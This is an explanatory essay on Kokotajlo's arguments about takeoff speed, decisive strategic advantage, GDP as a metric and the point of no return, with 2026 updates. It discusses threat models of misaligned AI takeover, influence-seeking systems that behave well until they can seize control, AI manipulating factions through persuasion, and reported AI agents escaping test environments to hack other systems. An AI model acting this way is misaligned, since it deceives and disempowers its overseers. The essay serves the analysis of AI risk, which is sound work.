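# Daniel Kokotajlo on Decisive Strategic Advantage and GDP in a Continuous AI Takeoff

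## The gradualist view and its use of economic growth

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is the executive director of the AI Futures Project, which writes detailed forecasts of how AI might develop. In the group's scenario "AI 2027", companies automate AI research in 2027 and an intelligence explosion follows. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, in August 2026 that the scenario had spread more widely than expected.

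Some years earlier he had published three posts on how AI might come to dominate the world and how people might foresee it. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (August 2019) argued that one project could gain the power to take over the world even if AI improved gradually. *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (October 2020) argued that forecasters should try to predict when people will lose most of their influence over the outcome. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (December 29, 2020) added that economic growth is a poor guide to when that will happen.

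All three posts respond to a view that was common among people who worried about AI. It holds that AI will improve gradually and in many places at once, and that the world economy will visibly speed up as it does. People will therefore have some warning, and no single project will be able to dictate terms. This view developed in opposition to an older one, in which one project leaves everyone else behind.

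### One project racing ahead

A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from modest influence on the world to far exceeding human abilities. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, looked at the last stretch of it, from human-level AI to AI far more capable than any human. He called that stretch slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of his chapter on the subject, gives the equation behind his thinking:

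Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose the AI comes to supply most of the effort itself, so that optimization power grows in proportion to its intelligence. Its intelligence then grows exponentially if recalcitrance is constant, and faster if recalcitrance falls.

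Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued for the fast end of the range in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues later collected the debate in a book, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, retells it. Hanson expected something like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with one invention building on another over decades. Yudkowsky expected that once researchers had human-like AI, extra computing power and the AI's own contributions would make it superintelligent. That might take anywhere from a few hours to a few years, depending on when one starts counting.

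Takeoff speed matters because it affects how much a lead helps. Bostrom calls a winning lead a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), which Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, summarized as technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. In some of the historical cases Bostrom looked at, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. A lead of that size may not matter much if takeoff lasts decades, but if it lasts days, the first project can finish before the second has begun.

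A project with a DSA would not necessarily use it, and Kokotajlo did not expect a human group to conquer the world. He worried that the leading project's AI might be misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its developers intended, and that this AI would take over. A project that aligned its AI might hold back and instead help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorized projects.

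### Christiano's case for continuous takeoff

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made the best-known case against this picture in his February 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He thought the real disagreement was about the years before anyone builds a very powerful artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do the wide range of things a person can. He expected weaker systems to have already transformed the world by then, whereas people who expected a fast takeoff imagined AGI arriving in a world that still looked much like 2018.

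The argument rests on two premises. The first is that a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, so somebody will be able to build a mediocre AGI before anybody can build an excellent one. The second is that the mediocre AGI would have almost as large an impact. Much of the support for these premises comes from a point Christiano added about profit. If someone can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been profitable for somebody else to raise half that sum and train an AI that could transform the world without taking it over, because they would have earned enormous profits for those six months. A fast takeoff would require many people to pass up those profits.

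History mostly fits the gradualist view. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* cites British GDP, which followed a smooth exponential curve through the Industrial Revolution, and chess engines, computers and ships, which all improved gradually. Christiano counted nuclear weapons as the biggest exception, but people had strong reasons to expect a jump in that case. He said that equally strong reasons to expect one in AI would go a long way toward persuading him, but he had not found any. Some argue that an AI able to improve itself would pull far ahead of everyone else. Christiano replied that an AI that was mediocre at improving itself would come first.

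The argument he found hardest was the comparison of humans with chimpanzees. The number of neurons rose roughly fourfold from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee without much effect, then rose by about the same factor from chimpanzee to human, and the result was language, mathematics and spaceships. If AI development has a step like that, the system just before it might be of little economic use.

Christiano answered that evolution selected chimpanzees for success at being chimpanzees, not for producing technology, and that skill at science or at passing on culture contributed little to that success. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at these things could therefore go unused for a very long time. AI developers, by contrast, will work directly on usefulness and will adopt any simple change that greatly increases it as soon as they can find it.

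Yudkowsky granted that this makes some difference. But he pointed out that evolution didn't select early humans for building nuclear plants either, and that brains shaped by chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans turned out to be general enough to do it. Christiano's reply seems strong enough to show that the chimpanzee case can't serve as a forecast, and the Astral Codex Ten essay comes to much the same conclusion. The reply doesn't rule out that a small change in design could add a great deal of ability at once, and neither did Christiano. According to the same essay, he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

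He called the gradual scenario "slow takeoff", a name that has confused people ever since. It is slow only in the sense that growth passes through intermediate stages. AI has a large effect on the world earlier than it would in a fast takeoff, and superintelligence need not arrive any later. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* proposes "smooth" or "soft" instead. A clearer term is "continuous takeoff", which means a takeoff without sudden jumps, in which slightly weaker AI has already changed the world by the time superintelligence arrives.

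### World output as the yardstick

Christiano wanted a testable version of his claim, so he stated it in terms of gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. He predicted that GWP would double over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and that an eight-year doubling would likewise come before a two-year one.

If output doubles in T years, its compound annual growth rate is g = 2^(1/T) − 1.

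| Time for output to double | Growth needed per year |
|---|---|
| 23 years (roughly the present pace) | 3% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

Christiano was therefore predicting several years at around six times the present growth rate before any year at around thirty times. Suppose the economy grows by 6, 12, 24 and 48 percent in four successive years. Output multiplies by about 2.2, so if it doubles in the fifth year, the takeoff counts as slow. If growth in the four years is instead 3, 3, 10 and 30 percent, output multiplies by only about 1.5, and a doubling in the fifth year makes the takeoff fast. Growth doesn't jump from ordinary to extraordinary overnight in either case. The test measures how sharply growth accelerates, which is related to continuity but isn't the same thing.

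AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), a page for which Kokotajlo was the corresponding author, applied the same comparison to the historical record. For each doubling of GWP in n years, it checked whether output had already doubled within 4n years or less. It found two apparent failures. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC without having doubled in any earlier 4,000-year stretch, and it most likely did something similar between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. Everything since then, including the Industrial Revolution, passes the test. This is decent support for Christiano, but one of the two failures coincides with one of the largest economic changes in history, and the figures for those millennia are very sparse.

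People came to use economic growth to define the arrival of advanced AI as well as to measure its speed. The researcher Ajeya Cotra defined transformative AI (TAI) as software that would make the world economy grow about ten times faster if people used it wherever doing so was profitable. From a starting rate of 3 percent, growth would rise to 30 percent a year and the economy would double roughly every 2.6 years, which falls between Christiano's two thresholds. Software can meet this definition before it is widely deployed, so TAI could exist while the growth statistics still look normal. Kokotajlo thought this definition much better than the main alternative, which dated the arrival of advanced AI to the first year in which GWP doubles, but he still objected to making economic impact the thing to forecast.

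### From gradual progress to safety

None of this yet says that a continuous takeoff is safe. The further step has two parts, one about power and one about warning.

At the start of his 2019 post, Kokotajlo paraphrased the gradualist argument about power, which he said he had heard several times from people who often cited Christiano. On this view, sudden jumps in technology are very rare, and no single project is likely to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined. Progress will spread among many projects through trade and theft, as it did in the Industrial Revolution. The leader will always have rivals only slightly less powerful, and coalitions will form to hold it in check.

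They had some reason to. In a guest contribution to Grace's 2014 post, Christiano wrote that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or in wartime stay within one country or coalition. A small group with a better technology still does research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless the technology is good enough to make up for the group's size. The group will usually do better to sell or lease the technology than to keep it to itself, because a technology is worth more when more people use it. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world.

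However, his claim was only about small groups, and people later drew a broader one from it. In the comments, he agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change in capability could well produce a DSA, especially if it surprised most of the world. He also thought a major power might do what a company could not. Kokotajlo's later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* quotes him as saying that it "wouldn't be crazy" for such a power to pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily.

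A gradual takeoff would also give people warning. If growth climbs through 10 and 20 percent on its way to 100, everyone can see that something enormous is happening. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes how people could use that time: they could test AIs slightly below human level, see how they behave, and bring governments on board. In a fast takeoff, the conventional view might still be that transformative AI was thirty years away when it arrived, and the safety work would have to be done in advance, without trial and error.

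Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has made a similar argument. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* quotes him as saying that a slower takeoff gives more time to solve the safety problem empirically and to adapt. The post was an attempt by two outsiders to make the best case for the company's reasoning, though they did not fully accept it themselves. It adds that regulators tend to act only after a technology appears, and that small steps would let developers use each generation of AI to help align the next.

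People also inferred from the absence of an economic boom that there was no danger. Among the examples Kokotajlo collected, some people told him that TAI had to be more than five years away, because otherwise AI would already be adding noticeably to world growth. Others said that anyone who gave TAI a 50 percent chance by 2032 must give nearly the same chance to 8 percent growth by 2025. Kokotajlo rejected both parts of the argument that a gradual takeoff would be safe. He held that a project could win without out-innovating the rest of the world combined, and that people could lose their influence over the outcome before growth changed at all.

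Christiano thought even gradual progress could be dangerous. In March 2019, five months before Kokotajlo's first post, he published *What failure looks like*, which describes two ways things could go badly wrong while AI spreads through the economy at a moderate pace. He thought faster progress would make both worse, but wrote that he was "scared even if we have several years".

One of the two dangers comes from influence-seeking systems. Training keeps systems that perform well, and a system that seeks influence has a strong reason to perform well because doing so gains it more. Such systems would be useful and appear harmless for as long as this served their goals. Then, in a period of strain such as a war or a serious cyberattack, a few automated systems might fail, their failure would cause others to fail, and people would be unable to recover control.

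The other danger involves no such break. Machine learning is better at pursuing goals that people can measure, such as lowering the number of reported crimes, than goals they can't, such as preventing crime. As more of society runs on it, companies and governments get better at producing good numbers, and people slowly lose the ability to direct society. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, and a state that tried to slow down would fall behind the others. Economic growth would not serve as a warning, because people really would be getting richer for a while, and because to "appear to be prosperous" is one of the measurable goals that Christiano expected the whole system to pursue.

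## Whether one project can pull far enough ahead

In his 2019 post, Kokotajlo granted most of the gradualist picture, including Christiano's prediction, as he had heard it, that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still saw at least a 30 percent chance that a single project or AI would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage. He argued that a lead of a few years or even a few months would be enough, and that a project could get one without producing more innovations than the rest of the world combined. He later found a serious mistake in the second half of this argument.

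### How long the lead would have to be

To compare the strength of countries across time, Kokotajlo borrowed the Elo ratings that chess players use. A player rated d points above an opponent can expect to score, per game,

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

so a 400-point advantage means winning about nine games in ten. He guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than Poland, and also about 400 points stronger than the entire world in 1910. He thought that on several occasions in the last 300 years the strongest country could have taken over the world of 30 years earlier.

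Much of his evidence came from warships. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and newer ships made those steamships obsolete about a decade later. He used "obsolete" to mean roughly that one new ship could defeat the combined fleet of the older type. He thought no country conquered the world in this period because none got 30 years ahead. A few great powers were always near the front, and they kept each other in check.

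If technology moves faster, a shorter lead should give the same advantage:

lead needed = 30 years / speed-up

At ten times the pace of the Industrial Revolution, a project would need a lead of 3 years. At a hundred times the pace, it would need 0.3 years, or a little under four months.

One commenter objected that the Germany of 1939 would have arrived in 1910 without its supply lines, and that 1910 industry could not have produced enough fuel and steel of the right quality, so the tanks would have run out of fuel. Kokotajlo replied that Germany could have conquered western Europe first and used what it found there, or reorganized its economy in a year or two. When the commenter pressed the point, he conceded that he might be wrong and called himself an armchair general.

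This weakens the example more than the conclusion, because an AI project would operate in its own time and could buy chips and electricity from the same suppliers as everyone else. The commenter's other example is harder to dismiss. When the United States invaded Afghanistan, most of the serious weapons there came from a war that had ended in 1989. The commenter thought this was close to the lead Kokotajlo had in mind, but the invasion ended in political defeat. Kokotajlo accepted the case but did not know what to conclude from it about AI. It suggests that a technological lead can win battles without giving lasting control, and a DSA requires control.

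Another commenter pointed out that the 30-year figure comes from large countries. A project that spends a billion dollars a year is about one hundred-thousandth the size of the world economy, so it would have to double about seventeen times to match it. Kokotajlo agreed that the lead needed must depend on size, and that he should think more about how. But he denied that income shows how close a group is to taking over, and gave the Spanish conquest of Mexico as a counterexample.

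### How a project could get such a lead

Kokotajlo used a simple model to explain how a project could build such a lead. Several projects discover ideas at different rates. Each can publish an idea or hoard it, and each can use its own hoard plus everything the others publish. The project with the largest hoard has access to more ideas than any other, even if the others together discover far more. If it adds to its hoard faster than its nearest rival, its lead in ideas keeps growing.

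A project that hoards its innovations can still lose some to leaks and spying. Kokotajlo expected only slightly more of both than in 2019, even if technology moved 10 to 100 times faster, because companies would still consist of people and would use much the same internet. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. England tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home by law, but whole economies leak much more than AI projects do. Investors, a parent company or a government could fund a project while it kept its innovations to itself. DeepMind, for example, had never made a profit and was losing roughly a billion dollars a year.

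In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading companies "go quiet" early in the transition. The front-runner starts a year ahead, but spying, sales and leaks cut its lead to six months. By then, he wrote, six months equals 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, assuming a pace 30 to 300 times the historical one. At Christiano's figure of 10 to 100 times, six months equals 5 to 50 years, which passes the 30-year mark only toward the fast end of that range.

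Rivals might also unite against the front-runner. Kokotajlo thought they would find it harder to share research than to agree on an embargo, because AI progress depends on a few talented people talking face to face. In the comments he added that a coalition would have to stop the leader from using the coalition's discoveries, and that a large part of the world can't keep secrets as well as one company can. Christiano didn't see why the leader could spy on everyone else so much more easily than they could spy on it. Kokotajlo expected two or three coalitions of nearly equal strength. In such a multipolar world, it isn't obvious that any coalition would have a DSA.

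Christiano's main objection was that companies sell access to their technology because the income pays for more research, so a project that refuses will have less money than its competitors and fall behind in computing power. He also argued that if the technology really made the project far more productive than everyone else, it could take over the world just by selling products. Kokotajlo answered that refusing to sell access hurts a project only in the long run, and that governments would tax or nationalize a company long before it could take over the world this way.

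Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, pointed out that a company can sell the use of a technology while keeping secret how it works, as Google does with its search algorithms. Kokotajlo liked this point. He also came to accept that in a booming economy, the people who could afford the leading project one year would be poor compared with those funding AI research the next. A project that sold nothing would then fall behind the others in funding growth, and its lead would shrink.

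A government could escape this problem by taxing the boom and spending the money on a secret project. Christiano had already conceded that major powers could pull far enough ahead, and he expected them to need less and less time to do so as progress accelerated. The remaining dispute was mostly about whether a company could do it.

### The mistake

In early 2021 Kokotajlo reviewed his own post and recommended leaving it out of a retrospective on the year's writing. The real problem, which as far as he could tell none of the commenters had caught, was that he had confused two ways of measuring a lead. One is the number of ideas the leader has that its rival lacks. The other is the clock-time lead, which is how long the rival would need to reach the leader's current position. When everyone innovates ten times faster, a lead of a given number of years requires ten times as many hoarded ideas.

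To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that at the pace of the Industrial Revolution each project gains 10 ideas a year, and that the leader is 30 ideas ahead, a lead of three years. Progress then becomes ten times faster. Each year 90 new ideas are public, the leader finds and hoards 10 more, and its rival finds and hoards 9.

| | Before the speed-up | Three years into it |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas the leader gains per year | 10 | 100 |
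| Ideas the rival gains per year | 10 | 99 |
| Lead in ideas | 30 | 33 |
| Lead in clock time | 3 years | 4 months |
| Lead needed for a DSA | 30 years (300 ideas) | 3 years (300 ideas) |

The leader has kept all its secrets and is slightly further ahead in ideas than before, but its rival can now catch up in four months. The leader gains one idea a year on its rival, so it would need another 267 years to build a lead of 300 ideas. That target is the same in both columns because, under Kokotajlo's rule, the required lead time shrinks exactly as fast as ideas become more frequent. Faster progress therefore brings a DSA closer only if it makes the leader's hoard of ideas grow faster than its rival's.

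If everyone instead hoards all their ideas, the rival passes through the same stages as the leader three years later. The lead stays at three years, but at the faster pace it grows to 300 ideas. Kokotajlo compared this to two identical cars accelerating onto a highway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. Public ideas are like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally, which reduces the time between them.

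The crucial number is therefore the share of progress that the leading project makes in private. Kokotajlo suggested that a company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably gain a DSA. He gave no calculation, and with the invented numbers above, whether 30 percent is enough depends on the pace of progress. If the leader finds 30 of every 100 ideas, its rival finds 10 and the other 60 are public, the lead after three years is 90 ideas, or about 15 months. That is much longer than four months but well short of three years. If progress then speeds up to 1,000 ideas a year with the same shares, the leader gains 200 ideas a year on its rival, and its lead passes 300 about a year later.

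He kept the claim that faster progress shortens the lead a project needs. He also still expected leaks and spying to speed up less than AI technology, so he thought a DSA was "probably" more likely this time than in the past. He did not know whether this was enough to make up for shrinking leads.

### Small groups that took over large ones

Kokotajlo also held that a group can gain control of something much stronger than itself. He imagined a company using lobbying and activism, rather than war, to take over the US government. Technology would make the lobbying and activism more effective, and the company's own AIs would usually have taken over the company first.

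His evidence came from three conquests of the early sixteenth century, which he described in a 2020 essay. Hernán Cortés overthrew the Aztec Empire, Francisco Pizarro overthrew the Inca Empire, and Afonso de Albuquerque captured key ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Cortés landed with about a thousandth as many troops as the Aztec capital had, and all three men received at most modest reinforcements from home. They had better weapons, but Kokotajlo thought the advantage was not overwhelming, especially for Afonso, whose opponents included the Ottomans. He doubted that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could have conquered Mexico. He guessed that experience made the difference. The invaders had learned from earlier conquests which alliances to make and which promises they could break, while their opponents had never faced anything similar. An AI might win the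 same way, by advising one group of people against another.

Many readers thought Kokotajlo had underrated disease. Matthew Barnett argued that smallpox and other Old World diseases had destroyed American societies, and that historians regard this as the main reason the conquests succeeded. Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Afonso's success. In the Americas, he thought, it could have reduced the empires' strength by 90 percent at most, which still left a tiny force defeating a far larger one. Barnett thought that a people that had lost nine-tenths of its population and its chain of command hardly counted as a civilization. Kokotajlo added the caveat that his conclusion held "in times of chaos & disruption, at least", but withdrew the caveat after reading three history books. Other commenters thought he had underrated horses and the gap in military technology.

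The objection about disease weakens Afonso's case least, but he took ports and trade routes and did not bring down an empire. The three cases are good evidence that a group's share of the world's soldiers or wealth can be a very poor guide to whether it will win. They are much weaker evidence about how often small groups succeed, which is what an estimate like 30 percent depends on.

### Leads and secrets in 2026

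Epoch AI, a research group, combines many test results into one index of AI capability. It found that every frontier model since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen. Epoch AI has since compared closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese. From January to May 2026, open-weight models were an average of four months behind closed ones.

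Estimates of the gap between US and Chinese AI vary a good deal. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the difference in performance at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that the gap could widen to as much as nine months. The gap also depends on the task. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent when British and American government institutes tested its hacking ability, while top US models averaged 76.2 percent.

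Four months is about the shortest lead that Kokotajlo thought could give a project a decisive strategic advantage, and only if technology advanced at a hundred times the pace of the Industrial Revolution. Technology as a whole isn't moving nearly that fast. The gap between leading projects is also smaller than the gap between countries. In Epoch AI's May 2026 data, OpenAI's best model scored about 159, Google's 157, Anthropic's 156 and the best open Chinese model 152, with overlapping margins of error. Eight points corresponded to about four months, so OpenAI's lead over Google was roughly six weeks. China has no single front-runner either. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasted three leading American companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones.

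However, the true gap between two companies could be larger or smaller than the index suggests. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who pointed out that AI companies have unreleased models more powerful than the public ones. The companies also run their AIs with perhaps 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users have.

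There is direct evidence of hoarding. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its staff had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might speed up its competitors.

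But Anthropic and its competitors sell access to their models while keeping their methods secret, as Wei Dai had suggested, rather than going quiet in the way Kokotajlo had imagined. Epoch AI lists many of the leading American models as available to paying customers, but with an unknown amount of computing power behind them.

Selling access still gives something away, because a rival can train its own model on the answers of a better one. This is called distillation, and Ahmed counts a crackdown on it among the pressures on Chinese companies. Rivals can also steal the technology. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Kokotajlo, thought that if a company soon trained an AI that could replace its best researchers, China would probably be able to steal the training recipe and maybe even the model itself. In 2019, Kokotajlo had thought it possible for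 a project to go as long as three years without a leak.

METR also estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the underlying measurement as 1.9 times on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

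Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much more productive researchers must be to explain this overall speed-up. Capability depends on computing power and methods, so if only methods improve faster, they must improve about 2 to 3 times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and only labor speeds up, labor must become 2² to 3², or about 4 to 9, times as productive. She raised the figure to about 10 because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about 12 times.

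That is far below the 10,000-fold gain that Christiano thought a billion-dollar team would need to outcompete the rest of the world, although the leading companies now spend much more than a billion dollars. The length of a lead depends more on who else is speeding up, and how. If Anthropic's competitors are accelerating equally through their own secret work, leads stay the same length in calendar time but contain more new ideas. If the acceleration comes mainly from methods that soon become common knowledge, leads shrink. A company pulls away only if its AI speeds up its research much more than its rivals' AIs speed up theirs. That is easier to imagine now that a company can do its research with an unreleased model that no rival can buy. But METR studied only one company, and the redacted evidence included its reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI.

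## The point of no return as a measure of takeoff

People trying to make AI safer need to know how long their work can still matter. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo defined the point of no return (PONR) as the day when people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. It might come years before an AI holds political power, and years before the world economy doubles within a four-year period.

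The question kept coming up when Kokotajlo talked to people about their careers. Suppose an AI will take over in 2035, but nobody can prevent it after 2030. Someone who plans around 2035 might spend six years on a doctorate and finish too late to do anything useful. Kokotajlo later added that his forecasts covered only points of no return caused by AI, and that people choosing a career should also consider when a nuclear war or a pandemic might make the choice irrelevant.

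The philosopher Toby Ord had made the same point about existential risks, which are threats of extinction or a permanent collapse of civilization. Climate change acts with a long delay, so people could lose the chance to prevent a collapse well before it happened. Ord advised focusing on "the time when you can do something about it".

### Three ways to be too late

Kokotajlo gave three examples of how the point of no return could pass while people still ran the world. In one, a developer has a superhuman AI that it has not yet deployed, and nobody knows how to align it. Other developers will soon have their own, and there isn't enough time to convince them of the danger. They will deploy misaligned AI, and only other misaligned AI will be strong enough to oppose it. Misaligned AI might still take years to conquer the world.

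Another example looks more like Christiano's continuous takeoff. Weak and narrow AIs spread through the economy and begin to speed it up, while their capabilities improve much faster than safety techniques do. Because people are making so much money, there is too much political opposition to slowing down or to keeping AI out of positions of power. More safety research or a political movement would have helped, but only if people had started earlier.

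In the remaining example, AI is good at persuasion and not very capable otherwise. The factions with the most money and data have the best persuasion tools, and debate becomes so tribal that nobody can get companies or governments to take AI risk seriously. The people worried about AI might also split into factions or get worse at finding the truth.

These three examples involve very different levels of AI, so no single capability milestone would date them all. The persuasion example is the easiest to test. One reader told Kokotajlo that most of the gain in persuasiveness probably comes from learning what an audience is like, and that further effort adds only moderately to it. However, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising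 real donations, so there was evidently considerable room to improve on skilled humans.

These results don't show what would happen if a chatbot argued covertly against its users' views for weeks or months, which might work better or worse than an open attempt. Kokotajlo's example also depends on what happens when several factions use such tools against each other, which experiments on individual opinions don't test. The factions' efforts might cancel out, or they might leave everyone more entrenched in their views.

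### Whether there is such a point

*The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* appeared on LessWrong, where a reviewer agreed that the time to prevent something is before it happens. But the reviewer objected that Kokotajlo had treated the point of no return as a fact about the world, when it makes sense only relative to a set of possible interventions.

The reviewer gave the example of a falling 1-kilogram ball, which gains 9.8 kg·m/s of momentum every second. If the only way to stop it is a net that can absorb 19.6 kg·m/s, it is too late to stop the ball after two seconds. With a net twice as strong, it is too late after four. Nobody can use the point of no return to decide how strong a net to buy, because it depends on the strength of the net.

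The same is true of people. Rose Hadshar (2023) pointed out in *What's going on with 'crunch time'?* that how easily someone can influence a decision about AI depends on their resources and contacts. An adviser to a president might still have influence long after an independent researcher has lost it.

The reviewer also thought that influence is lost continuously. On this view, people lost some when OpenAI was founded, some when the mathematician Norbert Wiener failed to drop everything and work on alignment in 1960, and some when the ancient Greeks did not discover natural selection. The reviewer thought someone as pessimistic as Kokotajlo should believe most of the loss had already happened. Kokotajlo's post did say that influence might disappear gradually and might have begun to do so years earlier, but the reviewer thought he had treated this possibility as an afterthought.

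Kokotajlo replied that he had always meant the PONR to be relative to a "we", a group with some influence over the future, and to measure the loss against the influence that group has today. Even if the group had much more influence five years ago, the PONR is when it loses most of what remains. He thought most readers had understood this, but he offered to label the idea a simplified model if he revised the post.

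This answers the charge that the PONR must already be in the past, but it doesn't give a date. Suppose a group's influence falls by 20 percent a year. Half of it is gone after about three years and nine-tenths after about ten, so the date depends heavily on how much loss counts as "most". It also depends on the baseline. If the group measures again next year from the influence it has then, the halfway point will still be about three years away. None of this matters much if influence collapses within a month, as it might when a company deploys a misaligned superhuman AI. The PONR therefore works well for the first of Kokotajlo's examples but poorly for the other two, where politics and public debate deteriorate over years.

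Influence could also grow for a while. Another commenter observed that people will understand the problem better later, so they may be able to do more about it even as their options narrow. For career planning, this weakens the case for always acting early.

### Five conditions for a slow takeoff

In December 2020, Kokotajlo used the PONR to redefine takeoff speed. He gave the name "crucial period" to the time leading up to the first major potential point of no return that AI might cause. A takeoff is slower, in his sense, the more fully five conditions hold during that period:

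- People get warning shots, which are smaller failures of alignment that they can learn from before a catastrophic one.
- The AIs that matter are varied, rather than all being adapted copies of one model.
- Many more people are much more worried about AI risk.
- Progress is multipolar, with capability spread among many projects.
- The world is already visibly strange. Important things are happening fast, and new technology has changed the strategic situation.

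The conditions in this list are roughly the benefits that gradualists expected from a slow takeoff. Kokotajlo uses them, rather than months or growth rates, to define "slow." Someone who accepts this definition can't cite a slow takeoff as a reason to expect warnings, because a takeoff without warnings wouldn't count as slow. They have to ask whether gradual progress will produce each condition, and it might produce some without the others.

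A commenter proposed adding foreseeability, the condition that nobody creates an AI with a transformative ability while most influential actors think such an AI is very unlikely within a year. Kokotajlo liked the suggestion and wondered whether to merge it with warning shots and risk awareness into one question about how surprised the relevant actors are when such things start to happen.

Another commenter complained that Kokotajlo had rejected economic growth without proposing a metric to replace it. The commenter thought economic power could at least give an upper bound, since an AI that controlled more than half of the world's output could probably take over by military force alone. Kokotajlo admitted that he had no good metric in mind. He suggested listing the skills that could bring about a point of no return if one faction, or AIs in general, had enough of them relative to everyone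 else, and then finding ways to measure each one. He had also conceded in the post that his definition lacked precise criteria, and said he would rather sharpen a vague definition of the right thing than use a precise definition of the wrong one. This is a reasonable research plan, but it leaves people who disagree about takeoff speed with no agreed way to find out who was right.

### The conditions in 2026

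Some warning shots have happened. Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Reuters (December 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. This is close to what Kokotajlo had in mind, since the failures fell short of catastrophe and regulators are responding to them. The companies may still not learn enough from them.

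The evidence on variety is mixed. Several companies train their own models, but one model often lies behind several products. For example, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) lists OpenAI's November 24 launch of a version of its model GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday conversation. A flaw in the underlying model could appear in every version. Distillation can pass habits from one company's models to another's, and companies that use similar training methods could develop similar flaws independently.

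Concern about the risk has grown inside the industry. On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee on September 30, according to the AI Futures Project's blog. In 2020 he thought governments and companies would need to become convinced of the danger, but that starting a political movement could easily do more harm than good. The letter and the hearing show that worried people can now get attention, but not that they can get anyone to slow down. In Kokotajlo's second example, the money at stake prevents a slowdown.

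Development is also multipolar, at least among released models. In May 2026 the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were within about two months of one another.

The world has become stranger too. According to AI Forecast Ledger, a mathematician at Anthropic announced in November that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, with the company's model Claude. But Kokotajlo's condition also requires that technology has changed the strategic situation, which a mathematical proof doesn't do by itself.

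If the crucial period is happening now, the takeoff looks more slow than fast in Kokotajlo's sense. But people can identify the crucial period only afterwards, because it is defined by the event that ends it. If the first major potential point of no return comes in 2027, 2026 falls well within the period. If it comes in 2040, we may learn little about the period from conditions in 2026, since governments could have merged the leading projects by then and the public could have stopped paying attention. Even afterwards, historians would have to judge what people could still have done at each stage, which raises the problem of the ball and the net again.

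### Measures that people can follow as they go

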